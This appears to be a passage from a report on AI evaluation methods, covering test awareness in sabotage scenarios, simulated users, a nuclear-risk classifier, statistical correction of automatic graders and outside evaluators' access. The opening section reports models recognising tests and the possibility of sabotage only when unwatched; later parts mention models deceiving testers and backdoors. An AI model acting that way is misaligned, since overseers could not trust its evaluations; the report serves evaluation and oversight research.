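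- The environment can look fake. When the researchers ran ordinary tasks from the institute's real work in the new environment, models could barely tell the transcripts from real ones. The best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, picked out the test 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.
- The task can look like a test. Models still recognised the sabotage scenarios, often because the stakes were so much higher than in everyday coding.

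In the sabotage scenarios, the preview of Opus 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases when it answered directly and 17.1% when it reasoned first. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. These mentions did not necessarily reflect a firm belief, and the models often continued as if the situation were real.

Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested. An automatic grader flagged a few cases, but human reviewers judged the ones they read to be false alarms. The result is reassuring about ordinary sabotage, but the tests would not have caught a model that sabotages research only when it has clear evidence that nobody is watching.

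They argue that suspicion caused by the task may be unavoidable and is sometimes harmless. If a model would be equally suspicious of the same task in real use, its behaviour in the test is still a fair guide. This is a good argument when the task comes up in real use, but a weaker one when no model has yet faced the situation, because there is no real case to compare with the test.

The models in both studies are now several generations old. Souly and colleagues expect more capable models to recognise tests more easily. OpenAI found more reasoning about grading and monitoring in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5 on a set of alignment tests, but such reasoning remained extremely rare on replayed conversations.

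### Simulated patients and real people

Evaluators can learn little from a single reply about how a chatbot handles a long conversation, in which a user may leave out important facts, misunderstand the answer or give up. Hiring people to hold thousands of conversations is expensive, so evaluators increasingly have a language model play the user. *SIM-UT* (2026) tests medical chatbots this way. It uses 37 scenarios combined with 5 patient personalities for a hearing-health service in South Africa, and 43 expert-labelled scenarios for a respiratory screening service in India. Each simulated patient exchanges up to ten messages with the chatbot.

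A test with simulated patients gives the right failure rate only if they behave like real ones. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems from a set of ten scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever source they would normally turn to.

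When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right kind of care in less than 44.2%. They did no better on either measure than the people without a chatbot.

Both the people and the chatbots contributed to the failures. People often didn't tell the chatbot everything that mattered. The chatbots often suggested a relevant condition, but among other suggestions, and the person left it out of their final answer.

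The researchers then replaced the people with simulated patients, who named a relevant condition about 61% of the time. The failure rate was roughly 5% for the model alone, 39% with simulated patients and more than 65% with real people. The simulation captured some of the difficulty of a conversation, but a company that relied on it would still have badly underestimated how many users would fail to name a relevant condition.

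The participants were acting out a written scenario, and someone with real chest pain might describe it better or worse. The chatbots are also old, and newer ones may ask better questions. Neither limitation explains why the simulated patients failed to predict the participants' results, since both groups talked to the same chatbots about the same scenarios.

### Why simulated users differ from people

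Research on customer service suggests some reasons why tests with simulated users can miss failures. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customers' requests. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people, gave more information at the start, and complained less when something went wrong. The models also tended to rate the agent more favourably than people did, so a model used as both user and judge can fail to expose a problem and then rate the agent too highly.

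Simulated users can make an agent look worse than it is, even though a cooperative user should make it look better. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench's retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They found that simulated users made agents look worse than they were on the hardest tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. An evaluator therefore can't correct the result by subtracting a constant.

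Changing only the model that played the user also moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. That is more than the difference many evaluators hope to detect between two versions of a product.

Simulated users substituted least well for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a test with simulated users could miss the failures that affect these groups most.

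Tests with simulated users may still rank systems correctly when they get the failure rate wrong, as tests with some synthetic images do. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites an earlier project, SimulatorArena, in which simulated users ranked AI assistants in much the same order as people did. SimulatorArena covered only maths tutoring and document writing. The user's aim is fairly clear in those tasks, whereas a patient may not know which symptoms matter.

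Simulated users are also useful for adversarial testing. OpenAI uses them in long conversations about self-harm and emotional reliance, where they pressure the model and adapt to its answers. These conversations can uncover failures that appear only after many messages, but OpenAI warns that their error rates, like those from its challenging prompts, don't represent average use.

### The nuclear classifier

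For some subjects, neither the evaluator nor the developer can see everything a realistic test would need, as with the nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA).

NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous information out of Anthropic's Claude models. They then wrote a list of warning signs that was not too secret to share with Anthropic. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier and tested it on artificial conversations, which it generated from examples the NNSA supplied. The NNSA checked the classifier's results, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

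The results, published in August 2025, were a detection rate of about 95% and no false alarms. The test used only a little over 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and the published percentages imply that only about 80 of them were harmless. By the rule of thumb from the first section, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%.

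Even a false alarm rate of 1% would matter in real use, because nearly everyone who mentions nuclear weapons has an innocent reason. If 100 out of 100,000 such conversations were worrying, the classifier would catch about 95 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so fewer than one in ten of its alarms would be justified.

The prompts may also have been too easy. Anthropic says they were clear examples of harmful or harmless exchanges, while real conversations are often ambiguous. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier. If the two sets overlapped or were very similar, the test would overstate how well the classifier handles new prompts.

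Anthropic announced that the classifier performed well on real traffic, which is encouraging, but it gave no detection rate or false alarm rate to compare with those percentages. When the classifier wrongly flagged conversations about Middle East news, a second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, recognised them as harmless because it had more context. The failure rate that matters to users is therefore the combined rate of the two systems, which the synthetic test didn't measure.

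The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than the original test, since the testers weren't writing prompts for the classifier. But they were deliberately asking dangerous questions, and someone who really wanted to build a weapon might hide their purpose more carefully.

The number of worrying conversations the classifier misses is the hardest figure to find. Someone would have to read a sample of the conversations it let through, and they would need permission to see users' messages and enough secret knowledge to recognise a dangerous one.

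## How can a small real sample correct the estimate?

An automatic grader can label thousands of private cases that nobody has permission to read, but it will miss some failures and flag some acceptable answers. OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations have this weakness. If people are allowed to read a small random sample of the cases, the evaluator can measure the grader's error on that sample and use it to correct the total failure count.

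### Correcting an automatic grader

The usual method is called prediction-powered inference (PPI). Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, built it on a technique from survey statistics. Count each failure as 1 and every other case as 0. Then

corrected failure rate = (1/N) Σ gᵢ + (1/n) Σ (hⱼ − gⱼ),

where g is the grader's label, h is the human label, N is the number of cases that only the grader labels, and n is the number that people also check. The first term is the grader's failure rate, and the second is the average difference between people and the grader.

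Suppose a grader finds failures in 3.0% of 10,000 cases. People then check a separate random sample of 400:

| | Grader: failure | Grader: no failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: failure | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| People: no failure | 2 | 378 | 380 |
| Total | 14 | 386 | 400 |

The grader missed 8 failures and raised 2 false alarms, so the average difference is (8 − 2) / 400 = 1.5 percentage points. The corrected rate is 3.0% + 1.5% = 4.5%. Its standard error is

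√(variance of h − g / n + variance of g / N) = √(0.0248/400 + 0.0291/10,000) ≈ 0.8 percentage points.

| Method | Failure rate | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 3.0% | 0.2 points | 2.7% to 3.3% |
| Human labels alone | 5.0% | 1.1 points | 2.9% to 7.1% |
| PPI | 4.5% | 0.8 points | 2.9% to 6.1% |

The grader's own interval is the narrowest but probably wrong. PPI gives a lower rate than the human labels alone because the grader flagged 3.5% of the checked cases but only 3.0% of the others. This suggests the sample happened to contain slightly too many failures. The PPI estimate is also more precise than the one from human labels alone, because people and the grader agree on 390 of the 400 cases and only the 10 disagreements add much uncertainty.

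The method requires a random sample from the same population as the other cases. A hospital that offers only its best-documented records for checking would bias the result. The evaluator also has to finish adjusting the grader before using the checked cases. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), using the same cases to train a predictor and to correct it makes the intervals too narrow. PPI also treats the human labels as the truth, so it can't correct mistakes in them.

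A bad grader can make PPI less precise than the human labels alone. If only 1 of the 14 flagged cases had been a real failure, the standard error would have been 1.4 points. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the grader a weight, λ, based on how informative it is:

corrected rate = human rate + λ × (grader's rate in the other cases − grader's rate in the checked cases).

Setting the weight λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. In the example, the best weight is about 0.8, which gives a corrected rate of 4.6%.

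### How many human labels does this save?

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the grader's labels and the human ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the formula

effective number of human labels = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)),

where N is now the total number of cases, including the checked ones. In the example, ρ² is about 0.5, so the 400 human labels are worth about 770.

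In Arawjo's simulations, a grader with ρ² = 0.4 made each human label as informative as about 1.5 labels without the grader, and one with ρ² = 0.6 made it as informative as about 2.3. Below 0.2, the grader was hardly worth using. Arawjo recommends 30 or more human labels for each system, and no fewer than 15. Even 30 is far too few for most safety tests, because at a failure rate of 5%, 30 cases would contain only one or two failures.

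Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the grader makes mistakes at least as often as the tested system fails, no unbiased correction based on a simple random sample can save more than half of the human labels, however many cases the grader labels. For a chatbot that fails in 1 of 1,000 conversations, saving more than half would require a grader that is wrong in fewer than 1 of 1,000. This is possible when a failure is easy to recognise, but difficult when the grader has to judge medical advice.

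The rate at which the grader agrees with people is a poor guide to how many labels it saves. The grader in the example agrees with people in 97.5% of cases but misses 8 of 20 failures. A program that never flagged anything would agree with people in 95% of cases and save no labels.

### Do the intervals contain the true rate?

Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which a confidence interval contains the true value, so a 95% interval should have 95% coverage. Arawjo ran a software package for these corrections on simulated data 717,600 times, with test sizes from 15 to 1,000, and found coverage close to 95%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found nearly correct coverage, using simulated graders that were right 60% to 80% of the time. PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than ordinary PPI intervals, while intervals from uncorrected graders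 contained the true value far too rarely. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) found that the approach also had nearly correct coverage when estimating a classifier's rates of correct detections and false alarms.

Skipping the correction is risky even with a good grader. In one of Arawjo's simulations, the grader and people had a kappa of 0.81, a level of agreement beyond chance that researchers usually call "almost perfect". Tests on the uncorrected labels still found a difference between two equally good systems about 37% of the time, instead of 5%.

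The intervals are less trustworthy when failures are rare. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) points out that missed failures are hard to find because they are among the many cases the grader didn't flag. In the example, 8 of the 386 unflagged cases are missed failures, and finding one more would raise the corrected rate by 0.25 points.

If people and the grader agree on all 400 checked cases, the formula treats the grader as perfect, although it could still be wrong in up to about 0.75% of cases. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary cases to the checked sample, one missed failure and one false alarm. With a sample of 400, this leaves the estimate unchanged but widens the interval by up to 0.7 points on each side.

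A correction based on a grader's mistakes on one model can be wrong for another, so reusing it to save labels is risky. Suppose the grader catches 60% of an old model's failures, as in the example, but only 30% of a new model's, because they are subtler. If the new model fails in 5% of cases, the grader will flag about 2.0% of all cases, and the old correction will raise the estimate only to about 2.5%.

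Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such differences in practice. The study measured graders with Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, the model Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when grading answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 when grading answers from Gemma 3. One comparison that reused the labels ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. PPI++ avoids this mistake by using human labels for each model's own answers, and its coverage in Fiedler's simulations stayed close to 95%.

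A statistical model of the grader's biases can't replace those labels either. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that the model's correction can come from the researcher's assumptions rather than from any measurement of the grader.

### Why this can't correct synthetic cases

PPI works because people and the grader label the *same* cases, so the evaluator can subtract one label from the other. An invented patient does not correspond to a real one, so the evaluator can only compare the average results for the invented group and the real group.

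Suppose a system fails on a share S of 10,000 synthetic cases and a share R of 400 real ones. The measured difference is R − S, and adding it to the synthetic rate gives a corrected rate of S + (R − S) = R. The corrected rate therefore depends only on the 400 real cases.

*AutoEval Done Right* (2024) uses PPI, but its "synthetic data" means machine-made labels on existing cases, not artificial cases. Hoang Thanh and colleagues do use artificial cases, but their limit on the failure rate still depends mostly on the labelled real ones.

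Synthetic cases made by rewriting real ones are an exception. A data holder could run a system on 400 real hospital notes and their rewritten versions, then use the differences in the results to correct the failure rate on thousands of other rewritten notes.

### Learning from earlier models

If several earlier models have taken both a synthetic and a real test, the evaluator can use their results to predict how a new model will do on real cases. Suppose four models failed on 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of synthetic cases and on 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of real ones. The evaluator would expect a new model that fails on 5% of synthetic cases to fail on about 2.5% of real ones.

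This assumes that the new model follows the same pattern, which it may not if its developer trained it on similar synthetic cases. Its synthetic failure rate might then fall to 1% while its real failure rate stays at 2.5%, but the pattern would predict a real rate of 0.5%.

The drone detectors in Zhi and colleagues' traffic test show how this can go wrong. Three of them scored, on average, 56% as high on real images as on synthetic ones. This ratio predicts that the fourth, Faster R-CNN, would score 14.8 on real images, but it scored 20.45. The difference in scenes may explain some of the error.

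Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, studied a similar problem on a much larger scale. They tried to predict a model's score on a whole test from only 50 items, using the full results of earlier models. They compared 11 methods on 19 tests, each with results from at least 84 models:

| New models | Average error: mean of 50 random items | Average error: best method for similar models | Average error: bias-corrected method |
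|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the earlier ones | 4.8 points | 2.7 points | 3.3 points |
| Better than the earlier ones | 4.6 points | 12.8 points | 4.0 points |

The method that worked best for similar models had nearly three times the error of a random sample for better ones. Only a close relative of PPI, which uses the new model's own results to correct the prediction, still beat the random sample on average. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) found the same pattern. Both studies predicted real scores from real test items, so predictions from synthetic cases will probably be worse.

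An evaluator can sometimes spot an unusual model in advance. *ProEval* (2026) grouped models by their results on one test. Three fell outside the main group, and their results on another test were harder to predict from those of the other models.

### Sampling more cases where failures are likely

Synthetic tests can also show the evaluator where to look. Suppose a chatbot does badly on invented questions about drug interactions, and such questions make up 500 of a hospital's 10,000 real conversations. The evaluator may read 400 conversations and draws half of them from this high-risk group:

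| Conversations | Total | Checked | Failures found | Failure rate | Each checked case stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions | 500 | 200 | 60 | 30% | 2.5 cases |
| Everything else | 9,500 | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 47.5 cases |

The chatbot failed in 61 of the 400 checked conversations, or about 15%, but this is a poor estimate of its overall failure rate because the sample contains far too many questions about drug interactions. Weighting each group by its real size, as in stratified sampling, gives (60 × 2.5 + 1 × 47.5) / 10,000 ≈ 2.0%. The standard error is about 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for a simple random sample of 400.

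The evaluator chooses the groups on the assumption that real failures happen in roughly the same kinds of conversation as synthetic ones. If a new model fails in other kinds, the estimate is still unbiased, because the evaluator also sampled the other conversations at random. But it will be less precise, and the interval can be badly wrong. In the example, a quarter of the estimated failures come from a single conversation. If the true failure rate outside the high-risk group is 0.5%, there is a 37% chance that the 200 conversations sampled there will contain no failures. The estimate would then be about 1.5%, with an interval from 1.2% to 1.8%, which excludes the true rate of 2.0%.

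In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested three methods that use a model's predictions to choose which cases people should label. They used credit card data in which only 223 of 142,404 transactions were fraudulent. With about 3,560 labels, the methods' 95% intervals contained the true fraud rate only 63%, 65% and 82% of the time. With random sampling, the intervals contained it 92% of the time, both with and without prediction-powered inference (PPI).

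Wu and colleagues suspect that the model's confident mistakes made the problem worse. The model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%, so the methods rarely picked them. A sample without any of these frauds makes the estimate too low and makes it look more certain than it is. This happened even though half of each method's selection probability came from ordinary random sampling.

The same reweighting works when each case has its own probability of selection. If a case is Q times as likely to be drawn as in an ordinary random sample, it gets a weight of 1/Q. The main condition, according to *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), is that every case that could fail must have some chance of selection. The paper also recommends mixing in ordinary sampling to stop any one case from counting too much. If half of the sample is ordinary, no case can have a weight above 2.

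*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used reweighting to estimate, from 1,000 answers instead of 10,000, how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt. This saves computing time but doesn't reduce the number of private test cases needed, because all the answers are to the same prompt.

### A procedure for a few hundred real cases

Suppose a data holder lets people read 400 real cases. An evaluator could proceed as follows:

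1. Define a failure and the population, and decide what failure rate would be acceptable. Even 400 randomly drawn cases without a failure only rule out rates above about 0.75%, so a stricter claim needs more real cases.
2. Ask the data holder to run the system and an automatic grader on all its other cases without showing them to anyone. If it can't, PPI isn't possible and the estimate has to come from the 400 cases alone.
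3. Use synthetic cases to fix the software, adjust the grader and find situations where the system often fails. Then stop changing the system and the grader.
4. Have a program draw the real cases at random, for instance 100 from a high-risk group and 300 from the rest. Record the size of each group.
5. Have people label the cases without seeing the grader's labels. A second person should label some of them too, to show how reliable the human labels are.
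6. Calculate the failure rate in each group, with and without the grader, and combine the groups according to their real sizes. Leave the grader out if ρ² is below about 0.2. If people find no failures in a group of n checked cases, report an upper limit of about 3/n for that group instead of relying on the standard error.
7. Publish the corrected rate, the rate from human labels alone, the sampling method and the grader's version. The data holder may not release counts as small as the 8 missed failures and 2 false alarms in the first example, so agree beforehand on what can leave. Report the synthetic failure rate separately, and don't average it with the real one.

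## Who controls access, and can the evaluator stay independent?

Even a sample of 400 real cases requires a data holder willing to let people read them. An enclave can hide a test from a company, and a trusted research environment can protect patients, but neither can make the company submit its model or the hospital open its records. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) add that these companies also largely decide what outsiders test, who pays and what the public gets to read.

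### Decisions that can bias a private test

A hospital that selects the test cases can leave out the ward where a model does worst. The evaluator can guard against this by asking for a count of all eligible cases and having a program draw the sample.

A data holder that approves the evaluator's code before running it can reject questions it doesn't want answered. The evaluator should keep a list of rejected requests and publish it with the results.

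The model owner normally chooses which version to submit. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and setting the evaluator tested, and that an update needs a new review.

Payment can also make an evaluator less independent. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and that payment never depends on the result. That rules out the most direct conflict of interest, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient.

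The choice of grader matters most when many answers are borderline. Suppose a chatbot gives 20 clearly dangerous answers and 30 debatable ones in 1,000 conversations. A lenient grader will report a failure rate of 2%, and a strict one 5%. If the company's staff do the grading, the evaluator should at least define failure beforehand and regrade a random sample of the answers.

Finally, the company may be able to delay or block the report. OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts require assessors to get written approval before publishing and classify the assessor's own work as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and several assessors have published after such a review. But readers can't tell how many reports never appeared. If three of ten evaluators find a serious problem and a company blocks two of their reports, the public sees eight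 reports, only one of them unfavourable.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult maths problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024. The problems were unpublished, and many people assumed that no AI company could see them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of them. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

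*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about this. They had signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email about the problems or use common online writing tools, to prevent leaks. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms:

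- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a "holdout" set of 50.
- Epoch may test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
- Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement to the public. It asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement.

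OpenAI therefore paid for the test, owned it, and used it to score its own model.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised on the forum and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who funded the work. Epoch was more critical of itself in a later statement, which said the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that *an* AI company was the sponsor.

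Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Several critics replied that Epoch should get this in writing. Others pointed out that a company can use a test's scores to tune its models without training on the problems. OpenAI responded that it had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3.

Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, he said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout set, which was still in development. Besiroglu's comment had given the impression that this set already existed.

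There is no evidence here that OpenAI cheated, but outsiders had to take its word for it, which is a problem for a test whose main selling point was secrecy.

The holdout set offers limited protection because OpenAI receives the 50 problems without the solutions, so its staff or models could try to solve them. The set is also small. If a model scored 25% on the other 250 problems, its holdout score would have to be about 13 percentage points lower before an evaluator could rule out chance. A double-blind test in an enclave could hide both the problems and the solutions, but only if the company agreed and did not already own them.

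### What embedded evaluators have agreed to

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started to receive such access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic argues that it can't publish all its safety information because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators can examine this information and publish their conclusions.

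OpenAI followed in November with four organisations. The terms of two of these pilots show how much control the company keeps.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on every request for more access, and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the report. Transluce takes no fee, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it finds that such a model deceives its testers, the finding will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not to the public.

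Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has sent six people to OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) allow OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. They also allow Apollo to publish something important it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

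Both evaluators may tell readers how the restrictions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will also list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This is probably the most valuable term in either agreement, because readers who can't see the missing evidence can still give less weight to a conclusion that lacks it.

Critics told NPR that the pilots fall far short of what OpenAI promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

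The fourth organisation in the programme, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models and will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it is weak evidence for anyone who doubts OpenAI.

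### What the law allows and requires

Some laws only permit a data holder to share data, while others can force it to. The table covers the main ones in the European Union and the United States:

| Law | Who may ask | What it reaches | Can the holder refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | Anyone with a legal basis | Personal data, including health records and conversations | Yes |
| AI Act: bias detection (EU) | No outsider; it lets companies use data themselves | Sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity | Yes |
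| European Health Data Space, from 2029 | Any person or organisation with a permitted purpose | Health data held in the EU | Generally not, once the authority has issued a permit |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 (EU) | Vetted researchers | Data of very large online platforms and search engines | Only on narrow grounds |
| AI Act, Article 92 (EU) | The European Commission's AI Office | General-purpose AI models | No, or it risks a fine |
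| HIPAA (US) | Anyone who meets its conditions | Identifiable records of healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors | Yes |

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the use of health data and other sensitive data unless an exception in Article 9 applies. The most useful exceptions for an evaluator are the patient's explicit consent, scientific research, and public health, which includes the safety of medical devices. The last two also require a basis in another EU or national law, so the rules differ between countries. The evaluator also needs a legal basis under Article 6. Meeting these conditions makes a test lawful but doesn't oblige a hospital to take part.

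White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that EU member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so evaluators should plan on the current rules.

Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as originally passed, lets the provider of a high-risk AI system use sensitive data to find and correct bias. The provider must show that synthetic or anonymous data wouldn't be enough, and it may not let other parties see the sensitive data. This makes the allowance almost useless to an outside evaluator, who would have to send the test to the provider and trust the result. In 2025, the Commission proposed extending the allowance to more AI systems and to the organisations that use them. The Council gave final approval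 to a package of amendments to the act in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Neither the original allowance nor the Commission's proposal gives an independent evaluator a right to the data.

The European Health Data Space regulation will do much more for evaluators. Article 53 permits the use of health data to test and evaluate algorithms, including AI systems, as part of research that benefits patients or healthcare. The evaluator applies to a health data access body, a public authority that normally has three months to decide. If the body issues a permit, hospitals and other data holders must supply the data. The evaluator then works in a secure environment and may take out only non-personal results.

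The regulation has been in force since March 2025, but its rules on research access don't apply until 26 March 2029 for most kinds of data, and 26 March 2031 for some others, such as genetic data. Very small companies don't have to supply data, and patients can opt out.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers request internal data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds them, study systemic risks such as the spread of illegal content, and show that they need the data and the time they ask for. A national regulator vets them and sends the request to the company. The company can object if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing the data would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but it must then propose an alternative. The article covers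 chatbot conversations only if they belong to a service that the European Commission has designated as a very large platform or search engine.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when it can't tell from documents alone whether the provider complies with the law, or to investigate systemic risks. The office can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

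HIPAA, the American health privacy law, lets a hospital share identifiable records for research if patients agree in writing or a review board waives that requirement. With a data use agreement, the hospital can also share a "limited data set" that leaves out names and other direct identifiers. The law doesn't cover properly de-identified records, and it generally doesn't cover what people tell a consumer chatbot. It never requires a hospital to give researchers anything.

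These laws leave a gap for anyone who wants to test a company's private model on a hospital's private records. From 2029, a European evaluator will be able to get the records without the hospital's consent, but the Health Data Space doesn't require the model's owner to bring the model into the secure environment. Article 92 gives access to models only to the AI Office and its experts.

According to Kalkar and colleagues, Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to undergo annual outside audits of catastrophic risks from 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers. California will certify evaluators but doesn't require any company to hire one. Both states' laws are aimed at AI companies, so they won't help an evaluator who needs a hospital's data.

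### Proposals for auditors' access

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out the most detailed plan. The lead author works at AVERI, the nonprofit that ran one of the double-blind tests of Gemini. The plan defines four "AI Assurance Levels", which tell readers how much an audit had to take on trust:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system.
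- Level 2 gives the auditor more private information and covers the company as a whole, including its security and decision-making. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach it soon.
- Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. At level 4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

Depending on the level of the audit, auditors would see the model's internals, training processes and governance records, and interview staff. The company might show particularly sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on its own premises. To protect their independence, auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard terms would stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor.

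Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, focus on access to the model itself. Black-box access lets an evaluator send prompts and read answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as activations. De facto white-box access lets the evaluator run any analysis on the model but not copy it, and full white-box access allows copying too. They argue that deeper access can reveal backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave and that ordinary prompts might never set off. They propose protecting the model with a mix of enclaves, supervised visits and contracts. In 2025 they considered on-site evaluation the best format but not yet feasible. By late 2026, OpenAI was arranging it.

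The two plans address different problems. Someone with full access to a model's internals could still miss that the company sells a different version. An auditor who reviews the company's records might notice that, but could miss a backdoor even if the records are excellent.

Neither kind of access helps much if the company can refuse it. Kalkar and colleagues therefore focus on how to settle disputes over access. The evaluator would write down in advance what it needs and why, and an oversight body would check that the request is proportionate. If the company objected, it would have to suggest an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. The evaluator could also conclude that there was too little evidence to judge the system, so a company couldn't pass by withholding information.

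Control over access also matters outside the big AI companies, because a right to demand data from a government agency is of little use if only the agency's supplier can produce them. Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data about the algorithmic system it used. When the state's auditor requested data, the agency failed to provide complete and reliable records in time, which delayed later audits.

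Many of the people behind these proposals work for organisations that carry out evaluations or might do so. For *Frontier AI Auditing*, these include METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the obstacles first-hand, but they would also gain if audits became compulsory. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluators and AI company staff often share social circles and ideas about risk, which independent funding wouldn't change.

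### Objections to outside access

**Security.** Every outsider with access is another possible source of leaks. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) calls leaks by evaluators unlikely but possible. Evaluators are also targets. METR reported two incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached no sensitive information. The usual solution is to have the evaluator work in an enclave or on the company's premises, so that the secrets stay where they are. This works well for model weights, but an evaluator who works on the company's computers has a harder time hiding its test questions from the company.

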